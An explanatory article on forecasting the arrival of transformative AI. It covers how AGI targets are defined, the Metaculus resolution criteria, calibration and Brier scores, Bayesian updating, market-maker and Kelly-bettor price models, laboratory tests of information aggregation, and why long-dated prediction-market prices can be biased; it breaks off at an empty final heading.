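# Using prediction markets and Bayesian updating to calibrate forecasts of transformative AI

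## What is being forecast and how a forecast is judged

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy or society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy proposed this definition in 2016, and researchers, companies and amateur forecasters have since forecast when transformative AI, or something close to it, will arrive. Forecasters call a probability distribution over the arrival date a timeline. They often give only its median, the year by which they think arrival is as likely as not. Published dates range from the late 2020s to after 2100, but many of them are for different events.

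A weather forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance finds out the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred such forecasts anyone can check how good she is. Nobody can check forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive this way, because it has not arrived. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list this problem first among their reasons for doubting anyone's calibration on the subject in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy research organisation RAND. Language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers directed and checked it. Judging how far to trust such a forecast therefore requires other evidence, such as the forecaster's record on questions that have resolved.

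Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored near-term AI forecasts against eighteen months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among the furthest off. But an error in eighteen-month forecasts does not necessarily carry over to forecasts of a date in the 2040s, and forecasters who do well on one kind of question may do worse on another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test in which AI forecasting systems did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") than on plain ones.

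### Capability, deployment and transformation

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages that someone might forecast. The first, capability existence, begins when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. The second, operational deployment, comes when firms and consumers widely use that ability in products or workflows. The third, societal transformation, begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics on a large scale. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work, belongs to the first stage, whereas transformative AI by definition belongs to the third. An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right.

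Suppose a forecaster expects a laboratory to have a system capable of most office work in 2030, ordinary firms to have reorganised around such systems by 2036, and growth statistics to look abnormal in 2045. These expectations are consistent, and if someone asks for her "AI timeline", she can truthfully give any of the three years. A colleague who agrees with her on every point can therefore seem to disagree by fifteen years if one of them answers 2030 and the other 2045.

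The size of the gaps is disputed. In American manufacturing, productivity gains lagged the adoption of electricity by two to four decades. But software spreads through the cloud almost at once, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a sufficiently capable AI might help to deploy itself. Sarma and colleagues do not assume that the old lags will hold. The ChatGPT figure seems to me the weakest of these points, since opening an account takes far less work than rebuilding a factory or a hospital around the technology.

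Some forecasters expect hardly any gap between advanced AI capabilities and their economic impact. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and treats serious disruption of ordinary life that same year as unlikely but realistic. *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* forecasts that economic impact will lag the most advanced capabilities, and raises the concern that the danger might come during the lag. For a reader concerned with catastrophe, the date AI reaches those capabilities may matter more than the date of its economic impact.

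Survey forecasts can depend heavily on the choice of target. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for "high-level machine intelligence" was 2047, and for "full automation of labor" it was 2116. They attribute the 69-year gap partly to deployment, which they assume full automation requires. Elsewhere they list the same gap as a framing effect, caused by how the organisers worded the question. If it is a framing effect, the gap is evidence of unstable answers more than of a considered view that deployment will be slow.

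Definitions of AGI also vary. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that "AI that can match humans at most tasks" leaves open which tasks count and which humans set the standard. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work". Other forecasters use the best human professionals in virtually all cognitive tasks as the standard. Some researchers object that no single threshold exists because AI abilities are uneven, so a system that beats people in 80% of domains may be close to AGI or very far from it, depending on the remaining 20%. Sarma and colleagues reply that "all tasks at expert level" is still a coherent target, though it makes intermediate progress hard to interpret.

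Leaving out the definition is worse. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the nine predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027". *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) is a Korean essay on whether that forecast can be graded. Lee notes that Benaich graded his previous ten predictions with some rigour, checking each one against all its conditions, and found two right, five partly right and three wrong. The AGI prediction has no conditions to check. By contrast, the expert panel LEAP, in Lee's summary, defines AGI as AI that outperforms top-tenth experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the human cost.

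### Where the forecasts come from

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, and observers read the price as a probability. Kalshi runs on real money, Manifold on play money. A forecasting platform such as Metaculus collects stated probabilities and scores them, without any trading; its headline figure is usually the community median, the middle of the users' forecasts with recent ones weighted more. (Many writers, Sarma and colleagues included, loosely call Metaculus a prediction market.)

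In an expert panel, an organiser asks selected specialists the same questions, sometimes repeatedly, as the Forecasting Research Institute does in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). A model-based forecast is a timeline computed from explicit assumptions about trends, computing power or research speed. For example, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 *Biological Anchors* model projected when the computing power available for training would reach levels based on estimates of the brain's computation.

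### The two Metaculus questions

When journalists cite "the Metaculus date for AGI", they mean one of two questions, each with resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether and when the event has happened. The easier question now concerns the first "weakly general AI" system. An older version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?*, used the AGI label, although its text described its bar as "arguably somewhat lower" than that of a related question. The harder question concerns the "first general AI system". Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* records its wording as of March 2026, when the median forecast from about 1,800 forecasters was September 2032.

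| | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot contest | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to unmask the machine |
| Language and knowledge | 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, sentences whose pronouns take common sense to interpret | 90% mean accuracy on MMLU, a question set spanning 57 subjects |
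| Problem solving | 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, read from images, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt |
| Action | All 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, after less than 100 hours of play | Assembly of a detailed 1:8 scale model car, or an equivalent, from human-readable instructions |

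Both questions require a single unified system to meet every criterion. The system must be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on a test item, for example, so four specialised programs joined together do not count. The full rules for the harder question appear in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, a play-money market that copies it. The question can resolve through a direct demonstration, a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. The copy also retains an older requirement of at least 75% in every MMLU subject, which Metaculus had dropped by March 2026.

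The unity rule, under which one system must meet every criterion, already matters. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relays a claim by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that three of the four "weakly general" criteria have been met and only the Atari game remains. But he credits a different model with each: GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. His examples therefore don't show that any single system has met all three. Developers' statements can also resolve a question, but fewer qualify than it may seem. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era". *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) interprets this as a historical claim, not a formal declaration of AGI. Because the remark mentions none of the criteria, it should not resolve either question.

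The "weakly general" question is a poor proxy for transformative AI. Metaculus describes all four items as tests that a typical college-educated person could easily complete, and a system could pass them without replacing any workers. The SAT clause creates the opposite problem, since it might disqualify a highly capable model because its developers trained it on too many old exams.

The harder question, which includes programming and robotics, comes closer to transformative AI but still concerns only capability. One successful demonstration of the model car is enough, and the question sets no limit on cost, includes no project lasting weeks, and does not require anybody to use the system. Sarma and colleagues argue that platforms have to narrow "AGI" to something verifiable, that narrow targets are easier to reach, and that crowd dates are therefore probably too early. This is persuasive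 for the exam-like criteria but less so for the robotics criterion, because an AI that did all the world's desk work and research but could not assemble the model car might transform the economy while the question stayed open. The Metaculus date could therefore precede or follow transformative AI, so it is unsafe to treat it as a bound in either direction.

Forecasters have tried other targets. Manifold's *AGI When?* uses only a high-quality adversarial Turing test. The Samotsvety post mentions a Metaculus question aimed at transformation itself, which concerns the first year in which world energy consumption exceeds that of every earlier year by 30%. Such a jump in energy use would be hard to miss, but AI might conceivably remake the economy without one.

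Two headline forecasts may not be comparable even when they use the same criteria. Manifold's copy of the harder question has shown an expected year of about 2036, later than the Metaculus median of 2032. Some of that gap could be real disagreement, but some is probably because an expected year is a mean. A small chance of arrival in the 2080s makes the mean later but barely changes the median.

### Calibration, sharpness and the Brier score

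A forecaster is well calibrated when events happen about as often as her stated probabilities imply. If she gives 20% to each of ten events and two of them happen, she is perfectly calibrated on this small sample.

The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

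Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Each of the two events that happened adds (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, and each of the eight that did not adds (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. The total is 1.60, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.16. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

Yet her forecasts are nearly useless to anybody who wants to know which two events will happen. She could have produced them by looking up how often such events occur and repeating that figure ten times. A second forecaster gives 0% to five of the events and 40% to the other five, which include both of the events that happen. He is also calibrated, and he scores 0.12. A third gives 100% to the right two and 0% to the rest, and scores 0. The three forecasters differ in sharpness, the degree to which forecasts move away from the base rate towards 0% or 100%. Sharpness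 only helps if the forecasts remain calibrated. Someone who gives 100% to two events and 0% to eight, and is wrong about one event in each group, scores 0.20, which is worse than the first forecaster's 0.16.

The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead. That is a large advantage, but 300 days is far shorter than most AI timelines. Sarma and colleagues credit the Metaculus community with strong calibration on its resolved questions, but warn that this record does not guarantee accuracy on an unprecedented event.

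These tools are poorly suited to judging timelines. If someone gives AGI a 20% chance by 2035, her score on that question will be 0.64 if it arrives by then and 0.04 if it doesn't, and neither score can show whether 20% was the right probability. Splitting the timeline into yearly questions produces scores sooner, but those scores are biased. If one forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and another gives it 2%, they will score 0.04 and 0.0004 if the year ends without AGI. The second forecaster will score better every year until AGI arrives, even if the first had the odds right, because every yearly question before then resolves "no".

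### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule governs how a probability should change when evidence comes in. It is simplest in odds, where a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a forecaster gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds they give it afterward. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

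Suppose a forecaster assigns a prior probability of 20% to AGI existing by 2035. Sarma and colleagues propose that long timelines be revised if an AI system completes a multiweek software project on its own. The forecaster thinks such a demonstration within the next year is 60% likely if AGI is coming by 2035 and 20% likely if it is not, a likelihood ratio of 3. If the demonstration happens, the odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43%. If the year passes without it, the likelihood ratio is 40% to 80%, or one half, so the odds fall to 1:8, a probability of about 11%. Updating a whole distribution of arrival dates takes more calculation, but the principle is the same.

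The 60% and the 20% are judgements, and people can disagree about them. A sceptic with the same prior might think long software projects are weak evidence of general intelligence, and put the two figures at 25% and 20%. The same demonstration would then raise the sceptic's forecast only from 20% to about 24%. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. This is consistent with Bayes' rule if their priors or likelihood ratios differ. News that is about equally likely whether or not the forecast event happens, such as one more record on an exam benchmark, has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly move the forecast.

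## How trading turns beliefs into a probability

Suppose a contract pays $1 if AGI, under some agreed definition, exists by the end of 2030, and nothing otherwise. A trader who gives this a 40% chance values the contract at 40 cents, so if she can buy it for 32 cents, she expects to gain 8 cents. Somebody who puts the chance at 20% would rather own the opposite contract, which pays $1 if AGI does not exist by then. He values that contract at 80 cents, so he would buy it at 68. Her 32 cents and his 68 cents add up to the dollar that one of them will collect. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) describes such Yes and No shares as typical of Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold, where a price of 32 cents implies a 32% probability.

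The trader has a reason to keep buying while the price is below her own estimate of 40%, and her purchases push the price up. On an exchange this happens through the order book, the list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. Suppose the book holds 50 Yes shares for sale at 33 cents and 200 more at 35, while the best offer to buy is 31. If she wants 100 shares immediately, she buys the 50 at 33 cents and another 50 at 35. Her $34 purchase moves the last traded price to 35 cents. She will probably stop before the price reaches 40 cents, because shares priced just below that offer almost no expected gain for the risk.

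### Hanson's market maker

Prediction markets usually have fewer traders than financial markets, so an order may wait a long time for someone to take the other side. As Yu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets*, explain, organisers usually deal with this by installing an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and accepts every trade. The economist Robin Hanson devised one of the most popular, the logarithmic market scoring rule. *LOPMM* (2026) gives its formulas. If the program has sold *y* Yes shares and *n* No shares, then

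C(*y*, *n*) = *b* × ln(e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*))

price of Yes = e^(*y*/*b*) / (e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*))

A trader pays the amount by which her purchase raises the cost function, C. The organiser chooses *b*, which controls how many shares it takes to move the price.

Let *b* be 100, with no shares sold yet. The price of Yes is 50%, and C is 100 × ln 2, or about 69.3. To raise the price to 60%, a trader must buy Yes shares until e^(*y*/100) reaches 1.5, because 1.5/(1.5 + 1) = 0.6. That takes 100 × ln 1.5, or about 40.5 shares. C rises to 100 × ln 2.5, about 91.6, so she pays about 22.3, an average of 55 cents a share. She collects 40.5 if the event happens, for a profit of 18.2, and loses the 22.3 if it doesn't.

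If she believes the true chance is 60%, her expected profit is about 2.0. Moving the price on to 70% would take 84.7 shares in total and cost 51.1, and she would expect to lose about 0.2. She does best by stopping at exactly 60%. Whatever a trader believes, she does best by moving the price to match her belief, because a trader who moves the price of the eventual outcome from *p* to *p*′ earns *b* × ln(*p*′/*p*). *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) explains that each trader in effect pays the previous trader's score and receives her own, so she gains by improving on the last forecast and loses by making it worse.

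The organiser pays for this service. The traders' combined profit depends only on the opening and closing prices, because the intermediate prices cancel in the sum. With two outcomes and an opening price of 50%, the organiser can lose at most *b* × ln 2, here 69.3. Setting *b* at 1,000 would make the price ten times harder to move and the maximum loss ten times larger.

The incentive to stop at one's own belief also depends on being able to afford the trade and caring only about expected winnings. A cautious trader, or one with only $10 to spend, stops earlier, so budgets affect the price. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) used Hanson's rule to forecast whether scientific findings would replicate. Their algorithmic traders had $500 each and their human traders $25 per market, so they set the liquidity to keep either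 group from dominating the price.

### A market of Kelly bettors

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, worked out what the price means if all the traders are Kelly bettors. A Kelly bettor maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth. On a logarithmic scale, halving her money is as bad as doubling it is good, so she never stakes everything on a bet she might lose. If her belief *p* is above the price *m*, she bets the fraction (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) of her wealth on Yes. If *p* is below *m*, she bets the fraction (*m* − *p*)/*m* on No.

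The market balances when traders want equally many Yes and No shares, and this happens at a price equal to the wealth-weighted mean belief:

*m* = Σ *wᵢpᵢ*

where *wᵢ* is trader *i*'s share of all the money in the market. Suppose a sceptic holds 60% of the money and gives the event a 20% chance, and an enthusiast holds 40% and gives it 50%. The price is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 50% = 32%. At that price the enthusiast stakes about 26% of his wealth and the sceptic 37.5% of hers. If the market holds $1 in total, each of them buys 0.33 shares, so the two bets match.

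When the event happens, each trader's wealth is multiplied by *p*/*m*. The sceptic's share falls to 0.6 × 20/32 = 0.375 and the enthusiast's rises to 0.4 × 50/32 = 0.625. Bayes' rule gives the same figures if we treat the initial wealth shares as prior probabilities that each trader has the right belief. The prior odds on the enthusiast are 2 to 3. He thought the event 2.5 times as probable as the sceptic did, so the posterior odds are 5 to 3, or a probability of 62.5%. If the two traders now bet on a second event of the same kind, with unchanged beliefs, the price will open at 38.75%. Had the first event not happened, it would have opened at about 28.8%.

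Neither trader has changed their mind. The price rises because money has moved to the trader with the better forecast. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated this with 100 traders who had equal wealth and fixed beliefs, drawn at random between 0 and 100%. The traders bet 150 times on an event with a true probability of 50%, and the price closely tracked how often the event had occurred so far. After 15 rounds, ten of which came up Yes, the richest traders were those with beliefs near two thirds. Wealth was spread across the traders' beliefs in the same way that a Bayesian who began with no opinion would have spread probability across the possible frequencies.

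Many gamblers bet only a fraction of what Kelly's formula recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to full Kelly betting on a compromise between one's own belief and the market price, which reduces the trader's weight in that price. If the enthusiast bets half the Kelly amount, he affects the price as though he had half his wealth, and it falls from 32% to 27.5%. Traders therefore express confidence through the size of their bets as well as through the probabilities they would state.

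### Does the price equal the mean belief?

How a price relates to traders' beliefs depends on how they bet. The economist Charles Manski questioned the usual reading of prices in a 2004 working paper. The final version, *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski 2005), assumes that traders are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about expected winnings, and have fixed budgets unrelated to their beliefs. Such a trader bets her whole budget whenever she sees even a slight advantage. If she thinks the probability is 33% and a Yes contract costs 32 cents, she spends her entire budget on Yes.

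The price therefore equals the share of traders whose belief is above it. Suppose a hundred people with equal budgets trade a contract on AGI arriving within three years. Seventy of them give it a 1% chance and thirty give it 35%. At a price of 30 cents, the thirty spend $1 each and get 100 Yes shares in total, while the seventy spend $1 each at 70 cents and get 100 No shares in total. The market balances at 30%, although the mean belief is 11.2%. Manski proves that if the price is *m*, the mean belief must lie between *m*² and 2*m* − *m*², so a price of 30% is consistent with a mean anywhere from 9% to 51%. This interval is widest at a price of 50% and narrows towards 0 and 100%, but for unlikely events it remains wide relative to the price. At a price of 5%, the mean belief could be anywhere from 0.25% to nearly 10%.

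Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that Manski had described a worst case. Their baseline model assumes traders with logarithmic utility, who in effect are Kelly bettors and stake more the further the price is from their belief. If wealth is unrelated to belief, the price equals the simple mean of traders' beliefs, which is 11.2% for the hundred traders above. They also tried other degrees of risk aversion and found that when beliefs were spread evenly over ten percentage points, the price was typically within one point of the mean. Doubling the spread widened the gap between the price and the mean, but the gap stayed small for ordinary levels of risk aversion.

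Wolfers and Zitzewitz also compared their models with data. On the eve of the 2004 American presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election traded at 55 cents, and polls suggested that 62% of the public thought he was more likely to win. They fitted several distributions of belief to these two facts, and the implied mean belief was always between 54% and 59%, even for traders who bet as Manski assumed. They acknowledge that this is a fairly easy test, because prices near 50% tend to be close to the mean belief anyway. A harder test used a survey that asked Americans how likely a diversified stock fund was to rise by 10% or more in a year. The answers averaged 31%, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Because opinion was so divided, the price that the models predicted depended substantially on how much risk traders were assumed to accept.

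Opinion on AI timelines is also very divided, and a contract on AGI arriving soon may trade at a few cents. Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that a price may be a less useful forecast under either condition, so their reassurance applies less well to such contracts than to elections. Other betting behaviour widens the range further. Yu and colleagues show that traders with exponential utility, whose willingness to take risks does not grow with their wealth, drive the price to a geometric mean of their beliefs. For the hundred AGI traders, that gives about 3%, so the same opinions could produce a price of 3%, 11% or 30%.

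Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) replied to Manski that defenders of prediction markets had never claimed the price was the mean belief, only that it was a good predictor, perhaps the best. This reply is sound for elections, because anyone can check old prices against results without knowing what the traders believed. Nobody can check AGI prices that way yet, so anyone who relies on one has to rely partly on a theory of what it represents. It is then hard to avoid Manski's conclusion that the price depends jointly on traders' beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk.

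### Laboratory tests

An average of opinions is useful only if the opinions contain information. Economists have hoped that trading would do more than average opinions, by combining pieces of information held by different people into a conclusion that none of them could reach alone. Laboratory experiments can test this directly because the experimenter knows what each trader knows and what the asset is really worth.

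Plott and Sunder ran eleven markets with students in Chicago, California and Ahmedabad (*Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*, 1983; published in *Econometrica* in 1988). In each period, the asset's payout depended on which of three states, X, Y or Z, was true. If it was X, half the traders learned that it was not Y and the other half learned that it was not Z. No trader knew the state, but the two clues together identified it.

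In one market the asset paid 50, 240 or 490 francs, an experimental currency. Suppose the three values are equally likely and the true one is 50. Traders who know only that it is not 240 should value the asset at 270, and those who know only that it is not 490 should value it at 145. If traders use only their own clues, the price should settle around 270. But a trader who had been told "not 50" would pay up to 365. When nobody bids above 270, an attentive trader can infer that nobody was told "not 50", so the value must be 50.

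Plott and Sunder found that prices approached the true value when traders could buy a separate contract for each state, or when a single asset paid every trader the same amount. Aggregation failed when a single asset paid different traders different amounts. A high bid might then come from someone with a favourable clue or from someone who would receive a larger payout, and Plott and Sunder suspected that aggregation requires traders to be able to tell these two reasons apart.

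The successful results came from five markets. *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* (Corgnet, Deck and colleagues, 2019) repeated those five with four times as much data, 144 participants and a preregistered plan, and could not reproduce the finding. In one period, the contract for the true state was worth 230 francs to the traders who valued it most. Its price averaged 215 francs in the original experiment but 98 in the replication. Two periods later the same contract was worthless, but participants still paid 78 francs for it on average. Across all the sessions, assuming that traders used only their own clue predicted prices slightly better than assuming that prices reflected everyone's clues combined.

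Some later experiments did find aggregation. *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (Corgnet, Deck and colleagues, 2020) found robust aggregation in a new design that combined features of the original ones, but concluded that it "should only be expected in limited circumstances". *Intermediaries and Information Aggregation in Fragmented Markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zhou, 2025) found it in a setting that looks harder, where the holders of the two clues were in separate markets, linked only by traders who held neither clue but could trade in both. Prices still came to reflect the true state once participants gained some experience over repeated rounds.

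In all these experiments, the traders' combined clues were enough to determine the answer. Nothing suggests that the combined private knowledge of every AI researcher and investor would identify the year AGI will arrive. Corgnet and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which even the combined clues left the asset's value uncertain, and the traders failed to aggregate what they knew.

### Forecasts without a stake

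On Metaculus, each user enters a probability or, for a question about a date, a probability distribution. Users risk no money, so someone who has studied a question for months cannot stake more on her forecast than someone who glanced at it. If she is confident, she can enter a more extreme probability, but it still counts as one forecast in the community median.

If the hundred AGI traders all posted their beliefs on Metaculus on the same day, the median would be 1%. It would still be 1% if the thirty enthusiasts raised their forecasts from 35% to 90%, whereas the price in a market of Kelly bettors would rise from 11% to about 28%. The median keeps a vocal or wealthy minority from moving the forecast, even when that minority is better informed.

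Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe a contest that shows how people behave when they lose no money by being overconfident. In Probability Football, players stated a probability for every game in an American football season and earned 100 points minus 400 times their Brier score for each game. A player who was certain gained 100 points if right and lost 300 if wrong. The organisers told players that honest probabilities would earn the most on average. Yet about 40% of the players gave a probability of 0 or 100% in at least a tenth of their games, and this group supplied only 5% of the top finishers. In a real market, such people would lose their money and with it their influence. Two dummy entries that copied market prices came seventh and ninth out of almost 2,000.

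The market prices beat nearly all the individuals, but simple averaging does too. In ProbabilitySports, a similar online contest mentioned by Beygelzimer and colleagues, the unweighted average of all forecasts outperformed 99.7% of participants. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also cite a 2004 comparison, based on the football contest, in which play-money and real-money markets predicted about equally well. Much of a crowd's accuracy apparently comes from combining many opinions, and it is unclear how much the stakes add.

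### Why the Bayesian result needs many resolutions

In the Kelly model, accurate traders gain influence as questions resolve because the losers pay the winners. Beygelzimer and colleagues measure accuracy by log loss, which is ln(1/*p*) when a forecaster gave probability *p* to what happened. They prove that over any series of questions, the market's total log loss exceeds that of any given trader by at most ln(1/*w*), where *w* is the trader's initial share of the wealth. For a trader who starts with 1% of the money, the limit is about 4.6, which is negligible when spread over a thousand questions.

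The limit guarantees almost nothing for a single question. Suppose a trader with 1% of the wealth is certain that AGI will exist by 2030, and everybody else is certain that it won't. The price is 1%. If AGI arrives, the market's log loss is 4.6 and the trader's is zero, which is within the limit. She then owns all the money in the market, but the question is settled and won't be repeated, so her new wealth can't improve its price.

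While an AGI question stays open, its price moves because traders revise their beliefs or because money enters or leaves the market. Traders may not follow Bayes' rule when they revise their beliefs. Some will profit by buying low and selling high before the question resolves, but that rewards them for predicting the price, which may never have been close to the truth. Traders must also be willing to tie up money for years, which separately distorts the price.

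A market could offer many AI questions that resolve sooner, so that traders who did well on those would have more money to bet on AGI. This would help to the extent that skill at forecasting next year's benchmark scores carries over to forecasting AGI. A series of yearly contracts ("AGI by the end of 2027", "AGI by the end of 2028") would test the forecasts more directly, but only for traders who disagree about those years. If one trader is confident that AGI will arrive in 2035 and another that it will arrive in 2070, both will give every contract before 2035 a probability near zero, so they will have almost nothing to bet on until then.

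## Why prices of distant or catastrophic outcomes can mislead

Manski's traders and the Kelly bettors compare a price with their beliefs as though the contract paid out at once. A contract on AGI existing by the end of 2035 would hold their money for about nine years. Suppose a risk-neutral trader puts the chance at 30% and can earn 4% a year elsewhere, while the platform pays no interest on her collateral, the money it holds until the contract resolves. A dollar invested elsewhere would grow to 1.04⁹, or about $1.42, over the nine years. A Yes contract has an expected payout of 30 cents, so she should pay at most 30/1.42, or about 21 cents. A No contract has an expected payout of 70 cents, so she should pay at most about 49 cents, which is its price when Yes costs about 51 cents. She therefore buys Yes below 21 cents, buys No when Yes costs more than 51 cents, and doesn't trade at prices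 in between.

A trader would pay at most 70 cents in total for the Yes and No contracts, because that is today's value of a dollar due in nine years. But the buyers of the two contracts must together put up a full dollar now.

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, derive the general rule. If money elsewhere grows by a factor β before the contract resolves and the Yes price is *p*, a trader stays out whenever her belief lies between

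1 − (1 − *p*)β and *p*β

With β at 1.42 and a Yes price of 30 cents, this range runs from about 0.4% to 43%. Two such traders will trade with each other only if their beliefs differ by at least β − 1, here 42 percentage points. Traders who give AGI a 1% chance would therefore not trade a nine-year contract with traders who give it 35%. Even someone certain that AGI won't arrive would pay no more than 70 cents for No, so no one would sell Yes at 10 cents.

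A long wait for the payout also pushes prices towards 50%. At a Yes price of 10 cents, a sceptic must tie up 90 cents to gain 10, while the person betting against her ties up only 10 cents. As the wait lengthens, more sceptics leave and the price rises. Page and Clemen show that this happens under a wide range of assumptions about how traders' beliefs are distributed. The result is a longshot bias, in which contracts on unlikely events are overpriced and those on likely events are underpriced.

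### Evidence from long-dated contracts

Page and Clemen tested the prediction on 1,787 markets from Intrade, an exchange where people bet real money on politics, sport and other events. They compared the prices in about 512,000 transactions with how often the events happened. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. The bias was stronger in prices recorded more than 100 days before resolution, and trading volume had no significant effect on it.

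Waiting is probably not the only cause of the mispricing. In the political markets, events priced at 20 cents happened only 10.9% of the time, and Page and Clemen had no firm explanation for why politics was so much worse. They also acknowledge that forecasts may improve near resolution because more information becomes available. Their longest market lasted 649 days, so applying the result to a nine-year contract is an extrapolation, although the cost of waiting does keep growing.

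Traders could have profited from the bias. In the second half of the data, buying contracts priced above 50 cents and selling those priced below it returned 9.55% on average. But a trader who discounted future money at 25% a year would have gained nothing from this strategy. The mispricing may have lasted because traders who could have corrected it had better uses for their money.

When savings accounts pay 5%, a trader who wanted only to make money would not pay more than about 95 cents for a contract that resolves in a year, yet Intrade's customers did. Page and Clemen suspect that some enjoyed gambling and others wanted to influence the published price. This matters for AGI contracts priced at a few cents, because sellers of Yes at those prices accept a poor return for a long wait.

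A more recent analysis in Asterisk (2026) covered Kalshi and Polymarket markets from January 2024 to March 2026. Higher trading volume went with greater accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample. Long-dated contracts thus seem to benefit most from heavy trading, but traders have the least reason to trade them. The analysis found only dozens of AI markets, with $25 million in total volume, mostly on which company would have the top model on a given date. Its author runs a company that sells AI forecasting, which competes with such markets, but the shortage of long-dated AI contracts does not depend on his opinion of them.

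### Paying interest and selling early

The obvious remedy for the cost of waiting is to pay interest on collateral. Suppose the platform invests the dollar behind each pair of contracts and gives the winner the dollar plus the interest. For the trader who believes 30%, the price range in which she stays out then depends on the gap between the platform's rate and what she could earn elsewhere:

| Platform's rate | Her return elsewhere | Buys Yes below | Buys No when Yes is above |
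|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 21 cents | 51 cents |
| 3% | 4% | 28 cents | 36 cents |
| 4% | 4% | 30 cents | 30 cents |
| 4% | 10% | 18 cents | 58 cents |

Intrade paid interest on balances above $20,000, at about the rate of a bank account, but the bias persisted. Page and Clemen suggest that the rate was too low, or that restricting it to large balances left out too many people. They also point out that a skilled trader who makes 2% on each short-term bet can earn more than 10% from five bets in succession (bottom row of the table), so the people with the best information may need the highest interest before they will trade a long-term contract.

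Traders who bet play money don't give up real investment returns, and their forecasts are apparently almost as accurate. But a player who cares about her ranking still loses something if her balance is locked up for nine years, because she cannot use it for other bets. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, relay a further concern, that traders get bored with questions that stay open for years. Paying interest on balances does not solve that problem either.

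A trader can also free her money by selling her contract before it resolves, but this doesn't remove the discount, because the buyer has to wait out the remaining time and will pay less for the contract. If everyone's belief stays at 30%, a buyer will pay about 29 cents one year before resolution and about 28 cents two years before. Working backwards in this way gives a price of 21 cents today.

Being able to sell early helps a trader more if she expects other traders to change their minds. If she thinks a Yes contract will rise from 30 to 40 cents within a year, she expects to make 33%, and a 4% return elsewhere hardly matters. Her purchase is then a bet on next year's price, which may or may not reflect a view about AGI. She also needs a buyer when she wants to sell, and in a thinly traded market her own sale may push the price down. Intrade's long-dated prices were biased even though its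 customers could sell whenever they liked.

### Payoffs in worlds where money is worthless

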